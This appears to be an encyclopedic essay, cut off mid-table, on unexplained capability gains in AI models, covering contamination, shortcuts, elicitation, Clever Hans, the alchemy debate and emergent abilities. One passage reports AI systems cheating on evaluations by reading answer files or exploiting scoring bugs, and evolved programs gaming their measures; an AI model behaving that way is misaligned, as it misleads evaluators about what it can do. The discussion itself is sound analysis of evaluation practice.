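# Unexplained capability gains in AI systems: set them aside or investigate them?

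## What counts as an unexplained capability gain

An unexplained capability gain is a success by an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or a rise in its success rate, that researchers did not expect from what they knew about the model's training, input or scale. When one appears, the test may be faulty, the model may have a useful ability that needs no further explanation before people use it, or something inside the model may work in a way that nobody has described. Researchers disagree about which of these to assume, partly because "should not be able to", "set aside" and "capability" each have several meanings.

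### Training and testing a language model

Most of the disputed results concern large language models, which are neural networks that learn from text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). A neural network passes its input through layers of simple connected units, and its parameters are mainly the numbers that set the strength of those connections. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, these numbers start out random, and training adjusts them until inputs yield the desired outputs. Programmers specify the learning procedure rather than writing in facts, such as that apples grow on trees, and they have to test the trained model to find out what it can do.

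Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A language model's loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The average loss over a large body of text falls smoothly and predictably as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Performance on individual tasks changes less smoothly, as CSET points out, so an accurate forecast of the loss doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of what the model will be able to do.

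Developers train a model in stages, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes for a general audience. Pretraining comes first and uses the most computing power; the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples. Fine-tuning continues the training on additional data, often to adapt the model to a particular task. Reinforcement learning rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward can come from human ratings or an automatic check, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct. All of these stages change the model's parameters, whereas a prompt, the text or image that a user submits to the finished model, does not. Even so, two prompts that ask for the same thing can produce very different outputs.

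Most current models are transformers, whose attention mechanism gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter for the prediction. An attention head is one unit of that mechanism. For each position in the text, it computes how much information to take from other positions and passes on a mixture of that information. Each layer has many heads in parallel. To find a mechanism, meaning the internal parts and steps by which a model turns an input into an output, researchers often look for heads that do a particular job.

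A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, and a benchmark score is not itself a capability. According to *ECBD* (2024), a framework for designing benchmarks, testers often cannot observe a capability directly and have to gather indirect evidence of it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across questions that make similar demands. It does not define capabilities by benchmark name, because a single test of broad knowledge may mix factual recall with multi-step reasoning.

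The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something exactly when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks to leave open whether a model is an agent. They include "reliably" to exclude luck. A program that picks every token at random, for example, has some chance of producing any answer a real model has given, but nobody would therefore say it can do arithmetic. The word "would" matters because performance depends on conditions. A person who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery keeps that ability in a badly lit room, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) similarly concludes that an AI system that fails a test does not necessarily lack the competence. A capability gain may seem surprising only because of an earlier failed test,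 and that failure is weaker evidence than it appears that the capability was missing.

### Grounds for expecting failure

When people say a model should not have been able to do something, it is usually because nobody trained it for the task, its input seems to lack the information the task requires, or smaller models showed no sign of the ability.

"Nobody trained it for this" is the loosest criterion for an unexplained gain. Language models are pretrained only to predict text, so in a sense nobody trains them for translation or arithmetic either. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that some writers call every ability "emergent" that develops implicitly during pretraining. By that definition, almost everything a model does would qualify. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, point out that the claim may mean either that the model saw no training data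 for the ability or only that the developers did not know such data was there. In the second case, they remark, training a language model is a very expensive way to discover what is on the Web. The claim that the data held nothing relevant is far more interesting, and whoever makes it has to examine the data.

Machine learning is meant to produce models that succeed on some problems beyond their training examples. Researchers call this generalisation, and it is difficult to say how much of it to expect. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, gave an example in *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*, a 2024 article in MIT Technology Review. A model learns to solve mathematics problems in English, then reads French literature, and combines the two to solve mathematics problems in French. Barak thought that statistics could not account for this.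 But the training included both mathematics and French, and lacked only the combination, so whether the ability counts as "untrained" depends partly on how the word is defined.

A judgement that the input lacks the needed information is about the test more than the model, and it can be wrong. The experimenter may be mistaken about what the input was. Harding and Sharadin note that a commercial chatbot may consult an external retrieval system without its web page showing this to the user. The information may also be present in a form that people do not notice. If a trained person sees nothing in a picture, that is good evidence about what people can see, but the picture may still contain the information.

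Comparing a model with smaller ones gives the most exact version of the expectation, because researchers can plot performance against size and extrapolate. Wei and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that if developers had only ever built large models, nobody would know how small ones performed, and the same ability would surprise no one. Whether a gain counts as unexplained therefore depends on which measurements researchers took beforehand. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that researchers still dispute whether such abilities appear suddenly, and that the apparent suddenness may come from the choice of metric.

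### Three ways to set a result aside

Setting a result aside can mean rejecting it as an artefact, something produced by the test, the metric or the experimental setup rather than by the ability the test is meant to measure. One example concerns model size. Classical statistics predicts that a model with too many parameters will fit the accidents of its training examples and do worse on new ones. In 2018 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that in certain models the error fell, rose, and then fell again as the models grew. Alicia Curth and her colleagues later called this pattern an illusion. MIT Technology Review reports that they traced it to the use of the number of parameters to measure a model's complexity, and argued that with a better measure the models might conform to classical statistics. Their rejection can be checked because it identifies a specific fault, unlike a general claim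 that there must be a mistake somewhere.

A different policy is to accept that the success is real and use the result without explaining it. Much of deep learning has advanced this way, by trial and error, and Belkin compared its recipes to alchemy. The MIT Technology Review article describes the attitude as "The tech works—isn't that enough?" before arguing against it. It may well be enough for a user, as long as the conditions of use resemble the conditions of the test. But someone who does not know why a model succeeds has little basis for saying which changes in conditions will matter.

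A researcher may also postpone the question because other questions matter more. This requires no view about whether the gain is real, and it can be reasonable when time and computing power are limited. But a gain in a closed commercial model may become impossible to investigate later, because companies alter and withdraw the models they offer as a service. Rogers and Luccioni warn that results on a withdrawn or altered model are no longer reproducible.

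### What a gain may signal

The case for investigating a gain depends on what it might be a sign of. One possibility is a mechanism that nobody has described. In Belkin's view, researchers had until recently thought that language models should not work, so the models' success meant that "something was fundamentally missing" from the researchers' understanding.

An unexplained capability gain can also be a hazard. CSET observes that if models at a certain scale suddenly became able to find and exploit critical software flaws, people would have less time to prepare than if the ability had grown gradually. A gain can be a concern before anyone has explained it. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. A gain can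 also remain hazardous after it has been given a mundane explanation. A recipe that a model has memorised can still be dangerous, though it is of no interest to someone looking for a new mechanism. Harding and Sharadin also let the standard of reliability vary with the stakes, since a single success may be cause for concern for some harmful outputs.

Some people read a surprising success as a sign of human-like understanding, which is the conclusion that goes furthest beyond the evidence. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes emergent capability from emergent intelligence. Its example is a calculator, which is highly capable at arithmetic because engineers built many efficient mechanisms into it, but is not intelligent as a result. The paper argues that language models have at best shown emergent capability. Rogers and Luccioni note that Bubeck and colleagues concluded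 in 2023, from newly written test questions, that GPT-4 had "a very advanced theory of mind" (the ability to work out what others believe and want). They add that at least two later studies reached the opposite conclusion. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that these models understand, but that doubt does not settle whether there is a new mechanism to find or a risk to manage.

### Candidate explanations

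A correct answer can come from a process that has little to do with the task. In a toy example from Harding and Sharadin, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the right answer without adding the numbers. Real cases are harder to diagnose. They have six possible explanations, and more than one can apply to the same result.

The metric may have produced the gain. A scoring rule that gives no credit for partly correct answers can make steady improvement look like a leap, and one that is strict about format can raise or lower a score even when the ability hasn't changed. Harding and Sharadin cite a coding test on which GPT-4 seemed to get worse between updates because the scoring rule didn't account for a superficial change in how the model formatted its code.

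Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, inflates scores and is hard to rule out. Rogers and Luccioni cite a finding that about 30% of the test items in three popular question-answering benchmarks had near-duplicates in the training data, and those training sets are tiny compared with a language model's. They also doubt that newly written questions are safe, because the available methods for comparing test and training data catch little beyond exact matches. In addition, OpenAI, the company behind GPT-4, could have trained its models on the tricky test cases that researchers submitted to its service, because it did not exclude such material by default until spring 2023.

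A shortcut is a cue that leads to correct answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. Harding and Sharadin describe a man who separates Ming vases from forgeries without error because, in his sample, the forgeries happen to be the vases in the worst condition. He would fail on a well-kept forgery. But if no well-kept forgeries existed anywhere, Harding and Sharadin would grant that he can detect forgeries, by means of a heuristic. Whether relying on a cue counts as a shortcut or an ability therefore depends on the range of cases in which success is required, and two researchers who assume different ranges can disagree about the same data.

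Elicitation is the prompting, formatting, tools or further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Better elicitation can raise a score sharply even if the model's parameters stay the same. CSET notes that telling a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematical tasks. If elicitation explains a gain, the ability is real and testers were wrong to conclude earlier that the model lacked it.

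Cheating means that a system gets its score by acting on the test instead of the task, for example by finding the file of answers or exploiting a bug in the scoring program. It mainly concerns systems that can run code, open files or browse the Web. Bengio and colleagues report that the exploitation of loopholes in evaluations has become more common. Cheating, shortcuts, contamination and metric effects are all deflationary explanations: they account for a result without crediting the model with the apparent ability. (A system that breaks into its own test may of course have shown some other ability, and a worrying one.)

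The remaining candidate is a mechanism not yet described. Researchers cannot establish one just by ruling out the alternatives, because nobody can list every way a test might go wrong. They need a control, a comparison run that removes or changes one suspected cause to see whether the result survives, and where possible, evidence from inside the model. Harding and Sharadin allow for such evidence when they say that a standard of success may apply to a model's internal states, such as whether it represents the property the task depends on. It is uncertain how compact the resulting account could be. *Large Language Models and Emergence* quotes earlier work on one model whose mechanisms can apparently be described faithfully only through "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". A researcher could have the whole graph and still be unable to say in a few sentences why the model succeeded.

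## Rules for responding to an unexplained result

People who get an unexpectedly good result must decide how to respond before they know its cause. Five rules recur in the debate: presume an ordinary cause, guard just as carefully against dismissing the result, do not chase every oddity, treat surprise as a lead, and use the result first and explain it later. These rules conflict less than they appear to, because some are about what to believe and others are about what to work on or put to use.

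### What there is to explain

A single high score may not need an explanation. In "Saving the Phenomena" (1988), the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward distinguished data from phenomena. Data are the records an experiment produces, such as a column of thermometer readings. Phenomena are the stable features of the world that researchers infer from those records. One of their examples is the melting point of lead. Repeated measurements give slightly different readings because the thermometer, the purity of the sample and the observer's eyesight all affect them. Theories of metals should explain why lead melts at about 327 degrees Celsius, but they don't predict each reading and don't have to.

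A benchmark score is a measurement, like a thermometer reading, and the capability, if there is one, is the phenomenon being measured. Much of the argument over unexplained gains is about whether a phenomenon exists at all. Getting the same score again doesn't settle that, since a bug in a scoring program will produce the same wrong score every time. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) draws on a distinction between reproducing a result, by implementing a method afresh and getting statistically similar values, and reproducing an inference, by varying the experimental setup and still reaching the same conclusion. Evidence for a phenomenon comes from reproducing the inference. Nguyen adds that this is hard in AI, where changing the settings often overturns conclusions about which method works best.

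Once there is a phenomenon to explain, a mechanistic explanation has to show which parts of the system produce it, what each part does, and how their arrangement yields the behaviour. Researchers test such an explanation by intervening on the system. If they disable a part that supposedly helps produce the behaviour, the behaviour should change as the explanation predicts. Finding a part that looks relevant is not enough. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) warn that researchers can decode a circuit (a group of connected units that seems to carry out one step) from a large network even when it contributes little to what the network does.

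An explanation can also be complete without being useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that anyone who has a network's parameters and an input can calculate every intermediate value and the output exactly. That calculation reveals no general principle. Millière and Rathkopf observe that a useful explanation picks a few causal influences and assumes that the others stay stable or matter little. When that assumption fails, the behaviour can fail too.

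### Presume an ordinary cause

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse named Clever Hans that tapped out answers to arithmetic questions with its hoof. A commission led by the psychologist Carl Stumpf examined Hans in 1904 and found no trickery. Hans could answer strangers' questions when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out a secret signal.

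Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew, for example by having people show Hans a number on a card they hadn't looked at. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer and nearly always wrong otherwise. He also failed when blinders kept the questioner out of sight. Pfungst eventually found that questioners were cueing Hans without knowing it. They leaned forward a little after asking, to watch the hoof, and raised their heads very slightly when the taps reached the right number. When Pfungst made these movements on purpose, he could get Hans to tap any number he liked. He also took the horse's part in a laboratory, tapping while people thought of a number, and found that most of them gave the same signal.

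The commission had been right that nobody was cheating, and its finding still did nothing to show that a horse could add. Pfungst, for his part, did a good deal more than doubt. He named a cue, removed it and watched the success vanish, then supplied it alone and watched the success return. (He also ended up crediting Hans with a real ability, which was to read movements that people could not see in one another.)

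A decade earlier the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had turned the underlying attitude into a rule for studying animals. The rule, later called Morgan's Canon, was that nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will account for it. It guards against people's tendency to see minds too readily. Morgan later added that the rule allows crediting an animal with a higher faculty when independent evidence shows that the animal has it. With language models it is less clear what counts as "lower". Memorising ten million sums sounds like a lower ability than learning to add, but a network may need far more of its parameters to do it.

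For language models, the most important version of the rule comes from Rogers and Luccioni, who expect anyone claiming that a model has an ability it did not learn from its data to examine the data first. This is impossible for a commercial model whose developer keeps the data secret. Even for open models, nobody has a method for relating a particular output to the amount and kind of evidence in the training text. Rogers and Luccioni therefore call abilities that go beyond the data "only a hypothesis (if not wishful thinking)". They also cite evidence that models' performance depends on their training data. In one study, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did better on older benchmarks than on newly released ones, as would be expected if the older questions had leaked into training. In another, the models' performance depended on how probable the words of the answer were in Web text.

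This is a sound rule about where the burden of proof lies, but if nobody can trace an output to the training text, "the model learned this from its data" is also a hypothesis, and presuming it does not confirm it. The presumption can also become unfalsifiable. A collection of trillions of words nearly always contains something that resembles the test, so a critic who accepts any resemblance as an ordinary cause will almost never find a result that counts against the presumption. Pfungst avoided this problem by committing to a specific cue that he could remove.

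### Guard equally against dismissal

Millière and Rathkopf think that the fear of being fooled has made researchers one-sided in how they assess language models. Their argument rests on an old distinction in cognitive science between performance and competence. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a student who panics may be competent but perform badly. Psychologists who study people take both possibilities seriously. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers who study language models worry almost exclusively about good performance without competence.

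Auxiliary oversight is the bias of assuming that a model's failure on a test always shows that it lacks the competence being tested. For example, a tester who wants to know whether a model is sensitive to grammar can ask it which is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared these approaches and found that measuring the probabilities directly often gave better results. Answering a question about grammar is an extra demand, separate from the ability under test. A tester who switched from asking the question to comparing probabilities could therefore see an unexplained gain even if the model had not changed.

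The amount of computation a model is allowed to use on an answer can have the same effect. Huginn-0125, an experimental model, repeats an internal step as many times as its user chooses before it produces any words. Millière and Rathkopf describe how it filled the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars to make lamps and had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. The model preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more, although its parameters and the sentence had not changed.

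Comparisons between models and people can mislead when the two are tested under different conditions. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that humans beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested clauses. But the humans had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a prompt with a few examples, they did as well as the humans or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the humans had faced.

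The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, applies directly to successes. It is the assumption that a model has no general competence if it reaches the right answers by a non-human route. A lookup table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, since it could not handle a new sum. But Millière and Rathkopf think a network that had learned a general procedure for adding would be competent, even if no human adds that way. They anticipate the objection that humans must be the standard because human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and because models learn from human text. They accept human abilities as a starting point for deciding what to look for first, but not as conditions that a system has to meet.

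Guarding against dismissal carries a risk, because a determined defender can excuse any failure. The dispute about letter-string analogies shows how hard it can be to tell an excuse from an explanation. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average human performance on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell repeated such puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the models had failed at counting, because a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models do badly without a programming tool.

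Millière and Rathkopf find that reply plausible. They count a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability in question. A critic would deny that independence here, because keeping track of an unfamiliar order may be part of carrying an analogy over to new material. An experiment can at least narrow the disagreement. If a model that gets help with the counting solves the puzzles and one without help does not, the reply gains some support. Without such a test, the claim that the model could solve the puzzles under better conditions is as unsupported as the claim that they must have been in its training data.

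Researchers can guard equally against both errors without treating them as equally likely. If most surprising scores turn out to be artefacts, a person who gives every new one even odds of being real is being credulous. Millière and Rathkopf ask only that researchers investigate by running experiments and looking inside the model.

### Do not chase every oddity

Jeffares and van der Schaar, two researchers at the University of Cambridge, argue that some results, even if real, may not justify the time it takes to look inside a model. They call these results edge cases, meaning findings that challenge intuitions about neural networks but play no prominent part in their practical use. They discuss double descent (the fall, rise and second fall of error that Belkin's group reported), grokking (in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training examples) and the lottery ticket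 hypothesis. By June 2025 the three papers that introduced these ideas together had 7,272 citations, and 149 of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference, mentioned at least one of the ideas by name.

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large untrained network contains a much smaller one, the winning ticket, that could match the full network's accuracy if trained alone. Evidence suggests this holds quite broadly. Training only the ticket would save a great deal of computing power, but the original way of finding it is to train the full network, remove the parameters that turn out not to matter, and reset the rest to their initial values. Years of work on finding tickets in advance have made little progress. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the hypothesis, has said he doesn't think people should still be working on it as a research area. But Jeffares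 and van der Schaar credit the idea with shaping how researchers now shrink networks and fine-tune them with less computing power, so they object more to how people study such phenomena than to studying them at all.

Jeffares and van der Schaar object to narrow ad hoc hypotheses, which are explanations fitted to one odd result that imply nothing about anything else. The objection goes back to Karl Popper, who criticised scientists for rescuing a theory with patches that had no testable consequences of their own. To show how easy it is to invent such a hypothesis, Jeffares and van der Schaar took published examples of double descent and grokking, rounded the networks' parameters to whole numbers, and counted the primes among them. The count tracked test performance in both cases. This doesn't justify speculating that hidden arithmetic symmetries in the training data favour prime numbers, because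 a researcher who searches through enough quantities after the fact will find one that fits.

A broad explanatory theory, by contrast, concerns how networks learn in general, and an odd result is valuable as a test of it. Double descent was worth studying because it seemed to contradict a principle that practitioners relied on when choosing a model's size. Jeffares and van der Schaar admit that whether an explanation is narrow or broad is partly a matter of judgement, but their criterion is that a broad explanation should predict something outside the setting where it was developed.

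They answer several objections. They don't want to forbid research done only out of curiosity, though they note that most people in the field hope for some practical effect. A more serious objection is that nobody can know in advance which explanation will prove useful. They reply that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one, and that funding bodies and individual researchers make such estimates all the time.

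This rule is fair for a phenomenon that hundreds of people have already examined. It is less convincing for a new one, when it is still unclear whether the phenomenon is an edge case. Researchers took years to show that lottery tickets were hard to exploit. The rule also applies only to results with little bearing on practice, so it gives no reason to ignore an unexplained gain in a model that millions of people use.

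### Treat surprise as a lead

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn remarked that a scientist who stops to examine every anomaly will seldom get significant work done. He used "anomaly" to mean a result that violates the expectations that come with an accepted framework. Yet discoveries begin with anomalies. Wilhelm Röntgen found X-rays in 1895 because he interrupted his work on cathode rays to ask why a screen was glowing across the room from a shielded tube. Kuhn notes that at least one other investigator had seen such a glow without discovering anything.

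Kuhn also described an anomaly that was resolved without changing the theory. For sixty years, physicists' calculations from Newton's theory gave only about half the observed motion of the Moon's orbit, and some proposed changing the law of gravitation. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics. Kuhn doubted that there was a general answer to which anomalies deserve sustained attention, but he suggested that a scientist may have reason to pursue one that calls a fundamental generalisation into question or blocks an important application.

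Computer scientists have also overlooked surprising results. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs. These researchers copy programs with random changes and keep the ones that score best on a chosen measure, such as how far a simulated robot walks before it falls. The programs often did something nobody had intended. Some exploited bugs in the simulator, some maximised the measure in a way that defeated its purpose, and some found solutions that the researchers had thought impossible. Researchers usually fixed the bug, adjusted the experiment and carried on, and told the stories as jokes at conferences. Lehman and colleagues asked for the stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and published 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers.

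The collection of anecdotes defines surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and acknowledges that surprise depends on the observer. It also explains that a program can surprise the person who wrote it, because for many programs even someone who knows all the rules can find out the result only by running them. It warns of hindsight bias, which leads people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. An anecdote that seems obvious to a reader was not obvious to the experimenters. The collection shows that surprises are common and that researchers under-report them. It cannot show what share of them are worth studying, because the organisers asked for good stories and then chose the best.

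Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for surprises in a system so simple that nobody could attribute them to an undiscovered part. They used three textbook procedures for putting numbers in order: bubble sort, insertion sort and selection sort. Normally one program with access to the whole list moves the numbers. In their version, each number had its own copy of the procedure, which used only part of the list to determine whether that number should swap places. They also froze some of the numbers, so that these did not always move when the procedure required it. The lists sometimes became less orderly before becoming more so, and with two of the procedures this backtracking increased with the number of frozen members. Between none and three frozen members, the researchers' measure of backtracking rose from 0.24 to 0.37 for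 bubble sort, but only from 1.1 to 1.19 for insertion sort. The code contained no instruction for dealing with a frozen neighbour.

Zhang and colleagues' best-known result came from mixed lists, in which each number was randomly assigned one of two sorting procedures. Neither procedure could check which one a neighbouring number followed. The researchers measured how much numbers with the same procedure clustered together. The measure started at 0.5, the value expected by chance, rose during sorting, and returned to 0.5 once the list was in order. For comparison, they also sorted lists in which the two labels assigned to the numbers stood for the same procedure.

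| Procedures in the mixed list | Highest clustering | Highest clustering in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |

In the control, even identical procedures peaked above 0.5, presumably because the highest point of any fluctuating series lies above its average. Compared with the control, the clustering is real but modest.

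Zhang and colleagues also give an ordinary explanation for the clustering. Selection sort took about 1,096 swaps on average to sort a list, against 2,449 for bubble sort and 2,483 for insertion sort. Numbers following the faster procedure would reach their places early and cluster there until the slower ones caught up and separated them. To test this, they allowed repeated values, so that equal numbers could stay next to each other in the finished list. The clustering then lasted to the end in the two mixtures that included selection sort, but not in the mixture of bubble and insertion sort, whose speeds are nearly the same. They conclude that the difference in efficiency can account for the clustering.

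Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University and the senior researcher on that paper, has since drawn a far stronger conclusion. In *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, a post on his blog, he cites the sorting experiments as evidence that even simple systems have goals and motivations that are not "in" the algorithm in any conventional way. He thinks people do not so much make minds as help them enter the physical world from a space of possible patterns, a process he calls ingression. He suggests that language models' sentences may only imitate an inner observer, while the system as a whole may contain a quite different mind that nobody has thought to look for. Levin acknowledges that the existence of such a space is highly controversial.

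Critics have replied mostly in informal venues. *Constraint, Not Ingression* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, says that physical constraint acting on different materials explains everything Levin cites, including the unexpected competencies of minimal systems. It argues that a pattern recurring in many places is a sign of a shared constraint, not of an origin outside those places. In the forum thread *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim relays an objection from the podcaster Brett Hall that once every number acts by itself, the experimenter is studying a crowd of simple agents rather than the classical algorithm. Such crowds have been known to produce complex patterns since at least John Conway's Game of Life in 1970.

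Hall's objection is a good one against the claim that familiar algorithms have hidden powers. But the post also says that "of course" agents with different strategies will separate, which sounds like hindsight, because bubble sort and insertion sort are different strategies and hardly separated at all. Levin's own inference has a larger gap. A behaviour that appears in no line of the code can still come from the code. Lehman and colleagues give the reason, which is that people often cannot tell what a program will do until they run it. The sorting experiments justified a second look, which produced an explanation in terms of speed.

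### Use it first and explain it later

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS (now NeurIPS) for a paper he and Benjamin Recht had written ten years earlier. In his speech, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. He granted that alchemy had worked up to a point and that alchemists had contributed to metallurgy, glass-making and medicine, but they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi thought alchemy was good enough for photo-sharing services, but that systems that govern health care or shape public debate should rest on verifiable knowledge.

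One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the values inside a network during training. Its inventors said that it worked by reducing a particular kind of drift in those values. Rahimi complained that practitioners repeated this explanation although nobody had established it. The following year, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues deliberately added such drift back and found that networks with batch normalisation still trained well. The explanation was probably wrong, but the technique was still useful, so either side of the argument could cite the result as support.

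Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Facebook, answered within days that the comparison was insulting and mistaken. He wrote that engineers have usually built things before anyone had a theory of them, such as telescopes before a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before a full theory of flight. He also offered a warning from his own field, which he believed had neglected neural networks for more than a decade because theorists could not guarantee that they would work, despite good evidence that they did. The best argument for using a method before explaining it is that demanding an explanation can suppress a method that works, while experience with the method may eventually make an explanation possible.

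Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, accept that steam engines came before the theory that explained them, but point out that the engines motivated thermodynamics, which went on to explain much more than engine efficiency. They expect something similar for neural networks and consider the conditions unusually favourable, because researchers can record every parameter and every intermediate value during training. They argue that the obstacle is the complexity of these systems, not secrecy about their workings. Some of the benefits have already arrived, such as rules for allocating computing power and for carrying settings over from small models to large ones.

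The steam engine is used as an example to argue for using a result before explaining it, but it also shows a weakness in that argument. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 came more than a century before Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, and boilers exploded throughout the interval and after it. Nguyen points out that most of the regularities known in deep learning apply only in closely related settings, unlike gravity, which acts on both a falling stone and the orbiting Moon. Rogers and Luccioni call it dangerous, even from a purely engineering point of view, to do without any theory of what a model is doing, because developers then cannot specify when it is safe to use. An unexplained ability can still be used, but the person who deploys it has to test it in each new setting, and the harm a failure could do should decide how much testing is enough.

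### The odds of a discovery and the price of a check

A result can be worth studying before there is enough evidence to believe it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that of 1,000 similar surprising results, 50 are real effects of a new mechanism and 950 are artefacts, so the chance of a new mechanism is 5% before any checks. Suppose also that 90% of real effects and 20% of artefacts pass a certain control. Then 45 real effects and 190 artefacts pass, so the chance that a result that passes is real is 45 out of 235, or about 19%. The table extends the calculation to further independent controls.

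| Controls passed | Real effects left | Artefacts left | Chance that the result is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| One | 45 | 190 | 19% |
| Two | 40.5 | 38 | 52% |
| Three | 36.5 | 7.6 | 83% |

Each control a result passes multiplies the odds of a new mechanism by 4.5 (0.9/0.2), and each failure divides them by 8. A result that starts at 5% drops below 1% if it fails the first control. Someone who announces a new mechanism after one successful control will be wrong about four times in five, even though the control worked as it should.

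The multiplication is valid only if the controls are independent. Two tests that use the same contaminated questions are closer to one test than to two. The quality of the controls also matters more than their number. If only 2% of artefacts could pass a control instead of 20%, a single pass would raise the chance that the result is real from 5% to about 70%. Pfungst used a control of this sort when he chose questioners who did not know the answer, because a horse that depends on the questioner for the answer has almost no way to pass.

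Whether to run a check depends on how much effort it takes and what it might bring. Suppose, for simplicity, that a check takes 1 unit of effort, a discovery is worth 30 units, and one check is enough to secure the discovery if there is one. The check is then worthwhile if the probability of a discovery is above 1 in 30, or about 3%. At 5%, the expected gain is 1.5 units for 1 unit of effort, so the researcher should run the check even while believing, at odds of 19 to 1, that the result is an artefact.

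That simplification makes the weaker control look better than it is. With the weaker control, a researcher who needs three passes before claiming the discovery must also run the later checks, and will miss about a quarter of the real effects because they fail a check by chance. The threshold then rises to about 6%, and the result at 5% falls just below it. With the sharper control, one pass provides most of the evidence needed, so the threshold is about 3.7% and the result qualifies again. So whether an unexplained result is worth investigating can depend on whether anyone has devised a good test for it.

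It depends even more on the 30, the value assigned to the discovery. When Jeffares and van der Schaar advise against chasing an edge case, they are in effect disputing that value, not the probability of the discovery. If explaining some quirk of small networks is worth only 2, a check that takes 1 unit of effort is worth running only when the odds are better than even. If the result might be a dangerous ability in a model about to go on sale, and finding out is worth 300, the same check is worth running at any probability above a third of one per cent.

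## Abilities that appear suddenly in larger models

In 2022 researchers reported that language models acquired some abilities abruptly as they got larger. The dispute that followed was confused because it combined three claims: that a jump in a score reflects a jump in the model's ability, that nobody could have predicted it, and that nobody can explain it. Any of these can be true without the others. Water boils abruptly, but at a known temperature and for reasons physicists understand. A benchmark score can jump because of how testers calculate it and still surprise everyone.

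### The jumps reported in 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. They looked mostly at few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new problem. On a graph of performance against model size, the line for an emergent ability stays flat at the level of random guessing, then rises sharply.

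Several of the paper's examples came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests written by many researchers. One covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it, and the model with 13 billion parameters did much better. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a blog post about the paper, likewise reports that performance on multi-digit addition stayed flat from 100 million to 13 billion parameters. At around the same scale, models also began to unscramble words and answer questions in Persian. Other abilities appeared only in larger models, at sizes that differed between model families.

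| Test | Model family | Parameters at which scores rose above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | Chinchilla | 70 billion |
| MMLU | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Word in Context (a test of word meaning) | PaLM | 540 billion |

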